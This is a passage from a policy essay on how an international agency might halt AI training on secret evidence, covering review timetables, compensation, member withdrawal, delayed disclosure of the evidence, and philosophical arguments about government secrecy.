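A halted developer would probably have to comply before it could contest the order. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two new models worldwide, citing a reported way around their safeguards and concerns about foreign access. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours and publicly disputed the order. This was a national order, and it concerned the use of finished models rather than training.

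European courts have made governments pay for acting on secret evidence that they could not produce. In May 2011 the European Union froze the assets of an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, for supposedly supplying equipment to a nuclear site that Iran had built without telling inspectors. The company sued the Council of the EU, where member governments had approved the listing. The Council said all it had was one government's proposal to list the company. In November 2014 the EU's General Court annulled the listing and awarded €50,000 for the harm to the company's reputation. It rejected a claim for over €7 million in financial losses because the company had not proved them adequately. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld both the award and the rejection in 2017.

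The award was tiny compared with the claim and came only after six years. A developer could have the same trouble proving its losses, because nobody knows what an unfinished model would have earned. The treaty could set a daily rate of compensation in advance, based on the cost of idle chips and staff, so that the developer would not have to prove lost profits.

Another Iranian company, Fulmen, challenged a similar listing, and the Council said its evidence came from confidential sources. The Court of Justice ruled for Fulmen in 2013. It said that judges could take precautions to protect secret evidence, but that if an authority withheld the evidence even from them, they would decide on the material they had. The same rule would suit the intercept in the invented case. An intelligence service could still refuse to show it to the reviewers, but they would then judge the halt as if the intercept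 did not exist.

The agency should not have to pay for every false alarm, since most justified halts may turn out to have been unnecessary. If it paid for those from its own budget while the whole world benefited from the others, it would order too few halts. Member states could instead pay the developer the daily rate from a common fund whenever the danger turned out to be unreal, since the developer bore a cost for everyone's protection. The agency itself would pay damages only for serious faults, such as hiding a test that contradicted the finding. If someone had forged evidence, the treaty should also let member states remove the officials responsible and suspend the voting rights of a government that supplied it.

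### Dates for the invented halt

Suppose the agency orders its six-month halt on 1 March 2030. A workable timetable might look like this.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | The halt begins. The agency publishes its summary, its advisers' votes, a cryptographic commitment to the file and the opening date of each part. |
| 8 March 2030 | Cleared reviewers receive the whole file and access to the model. |
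| 1 June 2030 | The reviewers publish their verdict and give a secret version to the council. |
| 1 September 2030 | The halt expires unless the council has voted to renew it. |
| 1 December 2030 | Partial opening: the test design, the number of attempts, the scores, the dissents and any flaws that operators have repaired. |
| 1 September 2032 | The company's training methods open, two years after training resumed. |
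| 1 March 2040 | Full opening, except for living informants and methods that still have no defence. An outside panel reconsiders these every five years. |

The agency could follow Project Zero's example and publish the dates at the start. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing the affected product and the date its deadline would expire within about a week of reporting a flaw, so outsiders know when they can object (Willis, 2025). The agency would have to leave out the product's name, but it could still list a sealed test transcript and give its opening date.

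Three months is a tight deadline for the reviewers, since Butler's committee needed five to review the British intelligence on Iraq. But they would examine one order instead of years of reporting, and they could rerun the main test. If they found the evidence too weak, the halt would end unless the council voted within two weeks to keep it and gave its reasons. The council should get that vote because it may have newer evidence and reviewers can be wrong too. If the reviewers found good evidence against only one company, the council could narrow the halt to that company.

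The September date needs more care. If the halt continued until someone voted to end it, the agency could keep it in place by delaying. If it ended whenever the reviewers failed to report, a government that wanted to resume training could obstruct them, for example by refusing to clear their staff. One answer is to extend the halt once, by thirty days, if the report is late, and then let it lapse unless two-thirds of the council vote to renew it. A government that had blocked the review would lose its vote on the renewal. A determined great power might ignore these rules, but it could also ignore the halt itself.

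Outside engineers would get their first chance to check the test at the partial opening in December. The example above allows nine months for repairs, but they might take two years. In that case, the agency should publish everything else and let the panel set a new date for disclosing the unrepaired flaws. The intercept would open in 2040 only if the intelligence service had accepted that date when it handed the material over.

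### Pressure to end a justified halt

Finke warns that a fixed end to an AI agreement would be a natural moment for lobbying, and that developers who expected no renewal could prepare to expand as soon as the agreement ended. Both could happen in the summer of 2030. Companies with billions at stake would press their governments to vote against renewal, and the public would have no attack or leaked intercept to look at, only a reviewers' report with gaps.

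The reviewers' report might itself do harm. If it said that the grid test was less convincing than the agency had claimed, but that secret intelligence made up for it, companies would quote the first half. But if the reviewers left that half out to protect the halt, they would be misleading people in the way that reviewers exist to prevent. Publishing a probability alongside the verdict would help. A statement that the reviewers put the danger at 10%, and that a halt is justified above 2%, is harder to quote selectively than a list of weaknesses, though many readers would still take 10% as an admission of failure.

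An expiry date could cause a disaster if the danger was real and the council was deadlocked. No arrangement removes this risk entirely, but the council could reduce it by letting training resume in stages, with evaluators testing each model before it went further, so that a failed vote would not release every developer at once. But a halt without an expiry date might never win agreement, since governments would be giving up a major industry on secret evidence for as long as others chose.

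### When a member leaves

Governments that dislike a halt may leave the agreement. Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. This is fairly short, since nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had a longer notice period.

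If a state gave notice on the day the hypothetical halt began, it could leave on 1 July, two months before the halt expired. The reviewers' report on 1 June would arrive a month before the state left, while it could still reverse its decision, but a five-month review would come out after it had left. North Korea made such a reversal in 1993, when it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and changed course before the notice period ended, although it announced its withdrawal again ten years later.

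Later disclosure could give states a reason to stay in the agreement, because they would know that someone would check the evidence, but it could also give them a reason to leave. A government that expected the file to embarrass its intelligence service might leave before the opening date, or stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. Russia did the latter with New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, when it suspended its participation and accused the Americans of breaking the treaty. Duties to preserve evidence and keep other members' secrets should therefore continue after a state leaves.

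The openings would also have to continue after the agreement ends. Finke would allow a single two-year extension of the five-year term, so an agreement signed in 2029 would end in 2036 at the latest, four years before the file is fully opened. The agency might no longer exist, and its staff would have moved on. The treaty would need to name and fund another institution to hold the file and carry out the remaining openings. The halt file would be harder to pass on than UNMOVIC's papers, because few archives could guard the weights of a dangerous model.

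## Does expected disclosure change how officials behave and whether others trust them?

A promise to open the file fully in 2040 could affect how officials behave when they order the hypothetical halt in 2030. An official who expects outsiders to read the test logs has a reason not to exaggerate the result or leave out a dissent. A government or developer that knows this has a reason to comply with the halt even though it can't see the evidence. The promise could therefore do some good in 2030 even if the disclosure came too late to correct anything. But this depends on officials caring what happens when the file opens, and many of them would have left the agency by then.

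### How delay weakens the threat

If 10% of an agency's officials leave each year, 0.9ᵗ of the original group remains after t years, which is 59% after five years and 7% after 25 years. Directors and staff on loan from governments would probably leave faster, so the table also includes a 25% annual departure rate.

| When the evidence comes out | Officials remaining if 10% leave each year | Officials remaining if 25% leave each year |
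|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 97% | 93% |
| After 5 years | 59% | 24% |
| After 10 years | 35% | 6% |
| After 25 years | 7% | less than 0.1% |

Only people still in office can be dismissed or lose promotions. Suppose an official gains 1 unit by exaggerating the evidence, loses 5 units if exposed while still in the job, and has a 10% chance of leaving office each year. The official also thinks there is a 50% chance that the opened file will reveal the exaggeration. With immediate disclosure, the expected loss is 2.5 units, which is more than the gain. With a ten-year delay, it falls to about 0.9 units, which is less than the gain. The break-even delay is just under nine years for someone who worries as much about a distant loss as a near one, and shorter for most people, who worry less about distant losses.

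The calculation assumes that people leave at random, but someone who has misled the council may choose to retire early. The few who remain after 25 years are also likely to be senior, and may help decide whether to open the file.

A punishment that still applies after officials leave office would help a great deal. If the official in the example would also lose 3 units when exposed, whether still in office or not, the expected loss would rise by 1.5 units for any delay within the official's lifetime, which is enough to deter the exaggeration. Legal liability and damage to reputation are the most obvious punishments of this kind, but both have a mixed record.

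Richard Helms, the CIA officer who played down the agency's knowledge of Oswald, did face a penalty for misleading senators about its activities in Chile. He pleaded no contest in 1977, four years after leaving the CIA, and received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence. Retired colleagues raised the money for the fine the same day, so exposure had evidently not ruined his reputation among the people whose opinion he may have valued most.

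A loss of reputation can also fall on people who did not cause it. In August 2013 David Cameron's government published the Joint Intelligence Committee's judgement that the Syrian government was very probably behind a chemical attack near Damascus. The judgement has held up well, but the House of Commons voted against military action, and Cameron blamed the distrust left by the Iraq war. Tony Blair, who took Britain into that war, had left office six years earlier. The risk that a future prime minister would lose a vote would have given a British official little reason not to exaggerate the evidence in 2002.

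### Colaresi's evidence from democracies

The political scientist Michael Colaresi has done the main work on whether later exposure makes governments more effective. He uses the term "retrospective oversight" for the bodies and laws that can later reveal and judge secret official acts. In his theory, a government needs secrecy to surprise an enemy or protect a source, but voters know that the same secrecy could hide incompetence or corruption. If they have no way of finding out later, they may refuse to support even an honest government's secret plans. They can tolerate secrecy if they expect to learn the truth eventually and can punish abuse. The prospect of exposure and punishment also gives leaders a reason to behave well.

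Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, built a dataset of three kinds of institution in democracies: freedom of information laws that reach national security, the legislature's powers of oversight, and press freedom. He then used a Bradley–Terry model, a method for estimating the strength of competitors from who beats whom. If country i has ability aᵢ and country j has ability aⱼ, the chance that i wins a dispute between them is

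P(i wins) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ)).

Two equally able countries each have a 50% chance of winning. If strong oversight added 0.5 to one country's ability (an invented figure), its chance would rise to 62%. The researcher can use the model to estimate how much of a country's ability is associated with its oversight institutions. The estimate accounts for the opponent's strength, because beating a weak opponent is poor evidence of an effective foreign policy.

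Colaresi found that democracies with national security oversight were more likely than those without it to win international disputes, and that they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. Democracies were most likely to win when they combined competitive elections with institutions that later reveal classified information. His 2014 book, *Democracy Declassified*, found that states with retrospective oversight also spent more on their armed forces, had more public support for military action, and were more successful in crises.

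The findings on spending and support are the closest evidence on the kind of trust a halt agency would want. If voters fund and support a government more when its secrecy is supervised, member states might do the same for an agency. But a country may also spend heavily because it is rich or has dangerous neighbours.

### Does oversight deserve the credit?

Countries with good freedom of information laws and capable legislatures tend to have capable governments in general. They are often richer, collect taxes more reliably and run better-trained armies, all of which help them win disputes. A researcher comparing countries could therefore attribute the effects of good government to oversight.

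Colaresi's statistical appendix, *Formal Models, Data, and Statistical Results* (2014), includes control variables, random effects and a check with a different oversight index. Random effects let each country be stronger or weaker than its measured characteristics would predict, but the estimates are still biased if unmeasured strengths are more common in countries with good oversight, which seems likely here. A more convincing test would follow countries that strengthened their oversight for unrelated reasons and check whether their results improved.

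Oversight might also improve leaders' decisions without making anyone trust the government more. Leaders who expect an inquiry may avoid disputes they are likely to lose, which would raise their success rate. For a halt agency, this effect might be more valuable than greater trust, because the agency would order fewer halts on poor evidence. But it would not mean that developers or other governments believed the agency.

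Colaresi argued that later oversight lets democracies keep more secrets in the present, but showed mainly that countries with such oversight did better in conflicts. Bell and Martinez Machain (2018), in *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis*, pointed out that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that these countries could conduct foreign policy more secretly. They used data on private mobilisations, in which a democracy prepares its forces without announcing it. If the theory is right, democracies with stronger retrospective oversight should find this easier, because their publics expect an account later. Private mobilisations are a better test of the secrecy claim than victories, but a skilled military may also be better at hiding its movements, so general competence could still explain any link with oversight.

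Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's committee for overseeing the secret services, raises a problem with what Colaresi measured. Most oversight bodies examine whether the services have spied improperly on their own citizens, and rarely look at foreign policy. A committee that checks wiretaps at home gives a prime minister little reason to be honest about a dispute abroad. If such committees are still associated with foreign policy success, good government in general becomes a more likely explanation.

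Formal powers may also be a poor guide to what overseers do. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) describes research that found large differences in how legislatures supervise the military within each of three groups: British-style parliaments, other European parliaments and presidential systems. The researchers had instead expected differences between the groups. Supervision varied with the number of oversight bodies, what they concentrated on, and how far the executive controlled them. Many democracies have no committee devoted to defence.

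The political scientist Tobias Gibson admired Colaresi's book but thought it neglected inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), Gibson also warns that adding more overseers can backfire, because oversight takes resources and each body would rather leave the work to another. A halt agency with fifteen council members could easily have this problem, since each government might assume that another government's experts had read the test logs. Giving the job to one named panel with its own budget would make it less likely to be neglected.

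Gibson disagrees mainly about timing, because he wants Congress to examine secret actions while they are happening. Colaresi's research can't establish how long disclosure can wait. A free press or a determined committee may expose a secret within months, so the results may be due more to quick exposure than to anything like a 25-year rule.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

In a rare case, officials at the American central bank learned almost overnight that their private discussions would become public. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has 19 seats, seven for governors in Washington and twelve for presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. But staff had quietly kept typed transcripts of the recordings.

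Most members discovered this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members could then reasonably expect transcripts of future meetings to be published too, and the committee formally adopted that policy in February 1995. Chairman Alan Greenspan had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

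Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. They studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, so they had to improvise more. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and measured what each person talked about with a statistical model that sorts vocabulary into topics.

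On average, members used 53% more numbers in the first part after the discovery. In the second part they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of this may have had other causes, because the economy was also changing and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections.

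To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues looked at who changed most. An expert with a long record has less to prove, so publication should affect newer members more. Their model was

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φ(Dₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ,

where y is some feature of member i's speech at meeting t, E is years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and D is 1 after the discovery and 0 before. The term α allows for each person's usual way of speaking, δ for anything that affected everyone at a particular meeting, and ε for what remains unexplained. The important number is φ, which shows whether the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

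They then compared a member with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience. The table shows how much more the newer member's behaviour changed, as a percentage of the committee's average before the discovery.

| Behaviour | Extra change in the newer member |
|---|---|
| Numbers used when describing the economy | +48% |
| Time spent on data when describing the economy | +24% |
| Statements made when discussing policy | −34% |
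| Questions asked when discussing policy | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan's proposal | +3.5% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, but a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newer members prepare more and also conform more. They think the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm of conformity, because newer members' choice of topics better predicted what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, talked about later. They caution that this does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

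A check by the researchers weakens the evidence on preparation. They repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990, and found an extra rise of 47.5% in newer members' use of numbers, almost the same as the 48% found with the real date. The estimate for the false date was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the researchers treat it as noise, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the 48% figure. The increase in time spent on data does better in this check, since the false date gave an effect in the opposite direction, but it loses statistical significance when the topic model changes. The fall in newer members' questions seems better supported, because the false date produced a drop less than half as large, which could also have been chance.

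Some disagreement may have moved outside the meetings. Calomiris (2020) reports that Federal Reserve governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them from 1994 onwards. The regional presidents, who work outside Washington, cast 72 in that later period. Calomiris thinks that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements before or after the meeting. Votes were already public before 1993, so the transcripts can't be the whole explanation. But a halt agency would have a serious problem if its council argued over a doubtful test in private and left reviewers a record showing only agreement.

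The FOMC's experience is encouraging because publication influenced committee members even with a five-year delay. It is weaker evidence that disclosure would deter misconduct. Committee members wanted to look expert to future employers, colleagues and historians, whereas an official would have to fear being caught to be deterred from hiding a failed test.

This conformity is worrying for a halt, because the junior adviser who doubts the grid test may be the person the council most needs to hear. Hansen and colleagues point to a possible compromise at the Bank of England. Its rate-setting committee spent one day in free discussion and the next reading prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. A halt council could likewise release its members' written reasons and let only cleared reviewers see the record of the informal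 debate. If advisers recorded their probabilities before the chair spoke, and not only before the vote, the file would also preserve doubts they were later too timid to voice.

### How a leader can earn trust by accepting limits

Officials don't earn trust by behaving well if outsiders can't see that they do. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) analyses this problem for American presidents. A president with honest motives may have secret evidence of a real danger, but a dishonest one can make the same speech. Voters and legislators who can't tell the two apart may refuse powers that they would give to an honest president.

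Posner and Vermeule propose that an honest president take a step that would be more damaging to a dishonest one. Before invading Iraq, for example, George W. Bush could have appointed an independent commission to examine the evidence for weapons, and publicly promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He would have kept the legal power to invade anyway, but breaking the promise would have done him serious political harm. A president who knew the evidence was weak would have had more reason to refuse to make that promise.

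The commission Bush did appoint, after the invasion, was a weaker signal. It might have suggested that he would accept scrutiny again, but it did not commit him to doing so. Posner and Vermeule add that a president who promises a review, acts, and then receives its verdict is bound only if someone can penalize a bad verdict. That condition is hard for any promise of later disclosure to meet.

Delay also weakens the signal a leader sends by agreeing to a review. Suppose half of all leaders are honest, and that 80% of the honest ones but only 20% of the dishonest ones would agree to a review within a year. A leader who agrees then has an 80% chance of being honest. If the review is 25 years away, more dishonest leaders will agree, because they expect to be gone by then. If 60% of them agree, and honest leaders still agree at the same rate, the chance falls to 57%, only slightly above the 50%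 for leaders overall.

Posner and Vermeule suggest several other ways for a president to become credible. A president can bring opponents into the government, because they could expose a partisan motive from inside. Franklin Roosevelt did this when he put Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments. Giving journalists access to decisions for later publication can also discipline officials while they are making them, although reporters may flatter the people who talk to them.

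The most severe option is automatic legal liability. Bush said that a surveillance programme covered only calls with at least one party overseas, but 26% of respondents in a 2006 poll suspected that the government listened to their calls. In principle, he could have asked Congress to let people claim damages whenever officials had examined a purely domestic call, whether or not anyone had been careless. A president who knew the assurance was false would probably not offer this. But the treasury would pay the damages, so the officials responsible might not be troubled by them.

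All these measures reduce a leader's control, and a dishonest leader can use that as an excuse to avoid them. Posner and Vermeule reply that accepting the limits is still evidence of honesty, even if refusing them proves little. This seems right, but a limit is worth less if the leader can later remove it. *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling* interprets the rules that American presidents set for their own targeted killings as an attempt to gain trust, and predicts that the rules will survive changes of administration. But Donald Trump loosened them in 2017, and two years later he cancelled Barack Obama's order to publish annual figures on strikes and deaths outside war zones. People who had accepted the secrecy because of those rules had no way to enforce them.

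An agency could bind itself more firmly than a president can if the treaty set out its duties and only the member states could change them. A cryptographic commitment would also help, although a later director could still refuse to open the file.

### An agency without voters

Colaresi's theory depends on voters who can remove a government, and its best results came from countries with competitive elections. A halt agency would have no electorate, but it would need governments to pay for it, share intelligence, admit its evaluators and enforce its orders. Those governments could punish an exposed abuse by withholding any of this support, without waiting for an election.

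Governments that had backed a bad halt might prefer not to investigate it, and one that had supplied a misleading intercept would have every reason to protect the officials who accepted it. Countries whose developers lost money would be most likely to demand the truth. A minority of members should therefore be able to start an investigation, because if it took a majority, the governments responsible for a bad halt could block it.

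Posner and Vermeule's argument about alliances suggests that an international body would start with some credibility, because when countries with conflicting interests must all approve an action, outsiders can infer that it doesn't serve only one country's private aims. A halt that both the United States and China supported would be more believable than one that either ordered alone. But this inference holds only if the voting countries' interests conflict on the matter at hand. If the United States and China stopped a promising developer in a third country, their agreement would be less reassuring, because both might gain from the loss of a competitor.

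A right to request documents would not be enough by itself. Honig, Lall and Parks (2019) note that research on access to information policies, which let people request records from public institutions, has produced very mixed results. They argue that these policies improve an institution's performance only if someone can stop officials from evading requests that might reveal misconduct or failure. They also expect enforcement to work better where political authorities supervise the institution closely. A halt agency could easily have such a policy without enforcement or close supervision, especially if its members were content not to know about misconduct or failure.

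Legal penalties would need special treaty provisions, because international officials usually have immunity for what they did in their jobs, even after they leave. The treaty could require the agency to waive that immunity for anyone who forged, hid or destroyed evidence, and give a court in a named country the power to try them. Officials should keep their immunity for honest mistakes, or they might avoid ordering a halt they believed was necessary.

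A financial penalty might be simpler. In 2016 British regulators began requiring banks to be able to reclaim a senior manager's bonus for up to ten years in some cases. A halt agency could similarly hold back part of each senior official's pay until the file opened fully, and keep it if reviewers found that the official had concealed evidence. An official who left in 2033 could then still lose pay in 2040. The reviewers would have to be independent of the agency's current leaders, who might be tempted to blame their predecessors.

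## Does a promise of later disclosure make present secrecy acceptable?

Even if the prospect of disclosure kept every official honest, a halted developer could still complain that it had to obey an order without seeing the reasons for it. Colaresi found that democracies with later oversight do better in international disputes, but a government can succeed and still wrong people. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether reasons given years later can make such an order acceptable. Their arguments mostly concern a national government and its own citizens, so they need some adapting for an agency that binds many countries.

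### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. It could not openly claim a right to do this, because small states would unite against it and other powers would compete for the same territory. Kant took this as a sign that the principle was unjust.

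The test allows some secrets because it applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail. Police can't announce when they will raid the local mafia, but they can announce that they keep the dates of raids secret. A halt agency could likewise announce that it withholds evidence when publication would help someone cause serious harm, and publishes it once the danger has passed. It could not announce a policy of labeling weak evidence hazardous, because nobody would then believe the label.

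On this view, the halt is acceptable or unacceptable on the day of the order, and opening the file in 2040 can't change that. The promised disclosure date matters only as part of the principle the agency could announce.

The main difficulty is that officials can describe the same act in many ways, and Kant did not explain how general the description should be. Suppose the agency hides five tests in which the model looked harmless. "Hide results that contradict us" would fail Kant's test, but "do whatever prevents a catastrophe" might pass. A defender of Kant could reply that the description must include whatever the affected people would most want to know, which here is that the agency hid contrary results. That seems right, but it requires a judgement about what matters to people, which Kant's test doesn't provide.

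A strong enough government may also not need to hide an unjust principle. If the United States and China declared that they would halt any third country's developer that threatened their lead, and nobody could resist them, publicity would not spoil the plan. Kant would not have to approve of it, because he thought failing the test shows that a principle is wrong, but not that passing shows it is right. He also had in mind an ideal, rational public, which could reject the declaration even if real countries were too weak to resist it.

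The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held almost the opposite view. He was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and he thought an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A follower of Sidgwick at the agency might exaggerate the grid test because the public would ignore an honest estimate of a 10% danger. This could conceivably save many lives, but it is a poor policy for an agency that has promised to open its files, because the public would learn about the exaggeration in 2040 and have reason to doubt every later warning.

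### Open debate about secret evidence

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson want real people, rather than Kant's imaginary public, to debate secrecy. As Mokrosinska explains, they argued in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that a policy's need for secrecy isn't enough to justify it, and that citizens must also be able to debate whether the secrecy is necessary and what form it should take. Thompson later called this second-order publicity. Under this standard, an agency could keep the file on a halt closed, but it would have to disclose that the file was closed, why, and under what rules.

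In *Deep Secrecy*, the law professor David Pozen (2010) describes three stages through which this kind of consent can work. People first decide openly how much secrecy to allow, then officials act in secret within those limits, and later the people find out and judge the result. For the invented halt, the first stage would be the national debates over joining the treaty. The second would be the order of March 2030, and the third would run from the reviewers' report that June to the full opening in 2040.

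When people have publicly agreed to secrecy in exchange for later disclosure, the disclosure fulfils that agreement, but it can't replace the initial debate. If the agency began to rely on secret evidence before any government had discussed the idea in public, a promise to open its archive would not make up for the missing debate.

The best objection is that people may not know what they are agreeing to, and Thompson accepts that the little they learn may not be enough for valid consent. Pozen discusses Gutmann and Thompson's example of the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that their government had military secrets, but hardly any could have guessed that these included such experiments. Legislators who approve secret evidence in 2029 might similarly expect the agency to halt a few enormous training runs. They might not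 expect it to close a university laboratory, or to use messages that one member state had stolen from another's companies.

Gutmann and Thompson offer a partial answer. They would let officials hide particular secrets, such as the name of a source, but not general plans and goals. Under that rule, the agency could conceal whose messages it had read, but not its policy of using intercepted messages. The treaty could list the kinds of evidence the agency may keep secret and require a new public debate before the agency adds another. Consent should also improve with experience, because legislators who had read the report on a first halt would know much better what they were approving when the treaty came up for renewal.

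### The right to assess a secret decision

Santoro and Kumar (2024), in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, ask for more than a general debate. They argue that a person fully enjoys a right only if nobody interferes with it arbitrarily and the person can know this. Where secrecy makes that knowledge impossible, the person must instead learn which restrictions apply and why.

They give the example of someone who lives on polluted land while others conceal the pollution. Nobody stops this person from moving away, and the pollution may never make them ill. But the concealment still wrongs them, because it prevents them from deciding for themselves whether to take the risk.

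Santoro and Kumar derive a right of assessment from this. A government may restrict people's rights on secret grounds only if those people can examine the grounds afterwards. It may have good reasons to delay that examination, but it can't refuse forever, and the law must set a clear time limit. Everyone who lives under the same laws may examine the case too, since the government could treat them the same way.

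A developer could use this argument even if every legislature had approved the use of secret evidence, because the developer still wouldn't know why the agency had stopped its training run. The pollution example also extends the claim to the people the halt was meant to protect. A hospital that doesn't know about a serious flaw in its electricity supply can't decide whether to buy another generator. So the agency would owe the hospital an account as well, although probably not until operators had fixed the flaw.

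Santoro and Kumar are defending civil liberties such as free speech, but they say the same analysis applies to any right that places a duty on others. It would therefore cover a company's property and contract rights, even if training a large AI model is not a civil liberty. The company's claim would be much weaker than a prisoner's, though, which might justify a longer delay.

### Why necessity may not give authority

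Mokrosinska thinks many defenders of secrecy rely on the wrong argument. They conclude that a state had the authority to keep a secret because secrecy was necessary for the state to survive or for its government to act effectively. For example, the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most basic business.

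Mokrosinska argues that appeals to necessity lead towards unlimited power, which is not authority. On this account, a state has authority only because moral principles support its power and limit it. An appeal to necessity allows the state to break those principles once a danger is great enough, but no rule can fix how great the danger must be, because a new danger can always seem to justify a lower threshold. Mokrosinska draws on the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who suggests listing every emergency that would justify suspending the law and then imagining one that isn't on the list. A government could claim that this new emergency was serious enough to suspend the list as well.

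Two cases illustrate this worry. After British ministers blocked the release of Cabinet minutes on Iraq, the Information Commissioner pointed out that they were supposed to use this veto only in exceptional cases. The most important minutes would always look exceptional, so they would never be released. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government took emergency powers, including the power to put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Two weeks later it used these powers against climate activists during a United Nations summit.

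Even if necessity gives no authority, people may later be glad that someone acted. Mokrosinska explains this with a distinction from the philosopher David Owen. Authority depends on reasons that officials could give before they act, whatever the result. Vindication comes afterwards, when an official has acted without such reasons and the community finds that, all things considered, it has no reason to regret the act. Owen insists that vindication does not justify the act in retrospect. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska compares vindication to cases of "dirty hands", in which people think that a politician did wrong but are glad that the politician did it.

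Suppose the treaty requires the agency's director to show the council all the evidence before ordering a halt. The intelligence service refuses to let the council see its intercept. With only hours left, the director orders the halt anyway. Years later, the file shows that the halt prevented an attack. On Mokrosinska's view, disclosure could then vindicate the director without showing that the director had the authority to give the order. A developer that refused to obey would have acted dangerously and perhaps selfishly, but it would not have defied a legitimate command.

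The obvious reply is that criminal law's exception for self-defence has not undermined the rule against violence. The exception stays limited largely because a court, not the person who used force, decides whether it applies. An agency that had to defend its claims of necessity before outside reviewers would be in a similar position. Mokrosinska answers that judges tend to defer to governments in a crisis, and reviewers of an AI halt might do the same. Whether they would is partly a question of fact, and the comparison with self-defence would become much more convincing once reviewers had ruled against the agency a few times.

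In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) argues that democratic authority includes a right to keep some secrets. An order from someone with authority binds people because of who gave it, whatever its content, so people don't need to know the content of every policy to be bound by it. But the policy must respect the purposes and legal limits of the authority, and citizens must be able to demand an account of it. She therefore rejects the idea that a government can claim privacy as a person does, since outsiders have little right to question what is private.

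Mokrosinska's dispute with Gutmann and Thompson is therefore narrower than it appears. All three could accept an agency that used secret evidence under published treaty rules, as long as everyone knew it held such evidence. Mokrosinska denies only that the danger itself would allow the agency to go beyond those rules.

Vindication is also an awkward standard for precautions, because Owen ties it to the good that an act has brought about. A halt may be worth ordering at a 10% chance of danger, even though about nine in ten such halts would prevent nothing. Officials who could hope only for vindication would therefore order too few halts. A community could take a broader view and not regret a false alarm, just as a householder need not regret buying fire insurance in a year without a fire. But the householder already had good reasons when buying the insurance. If the agency had equally good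 reasons on the day of the halt, and the treaty allowed it to act on them, it would have authority and would not need vindication.

### Confession and ratification

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that when officials have to break the rules, they should openly admit what they did and ask the public to ratify it. The public could endorse the act or excuse it, for example through a pardon or a law that protects the officials from being sued. It could also refuse, and the officials would then face punishment. Nobody has to pretend that the act was legal, so the rule stays intact for the next case. Officials also can't be sure of forgiveness, which should discourage them from breaking the law casually.

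Whoever controls the secrets also controls what the public sees when it votes. The director in the example could admit bypassing the council and release the frightening test transcript, but leave out five harmless runs. People would then ratify the halt on selected evidence, much as American senators voted on the Iraq war after reading a public paper that left out important doubts. Gross's proposal might make this worse, because an official who needs ratification has a strong reason to release whatever is most alarming.

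A treaty could address part of this problem by letting the official confess but giving reviewers control of the evidence. The reviewers would read the whole file and say whether the public had seen enough to judge. If someone later found that the official had hidden important evidence, the ratification would lapse.

Making officials confess is harder, because they have little reason to come forward if nobody knows there is anything to ask about. The CIA officer who had the interrogation tapes destroyed did not ask the public for forgiveness, and people learned of the destruction from a newspaper two years later.

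### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's main subject is the difference between secrets that people know exist and secrets they have never heard of. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction for private disputes, and Pozen applies it to governments. An agency's photographs of prisoners are a shallow secret if people know the agency is withholding them but not what they show, and a deep secret if people have no idea the agency has them.

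Most government secrets fall between deep and shallow. For Pozen, a secret's depth depends on how many people know that it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. A secret shared by ten lawyers and scientists from rival departments is shallower than one shared by ten spies from the same office, because the lawyers and scientists are more likely to disagree. Timing matters because early disclosure lets people influence the decision. If the CIA secretly planned to assassinate a foreign prime minister and announced it the day after the killing, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret. For this reason, he considers delayed disclosure second-best in theory, though sometimes the best option in practice.

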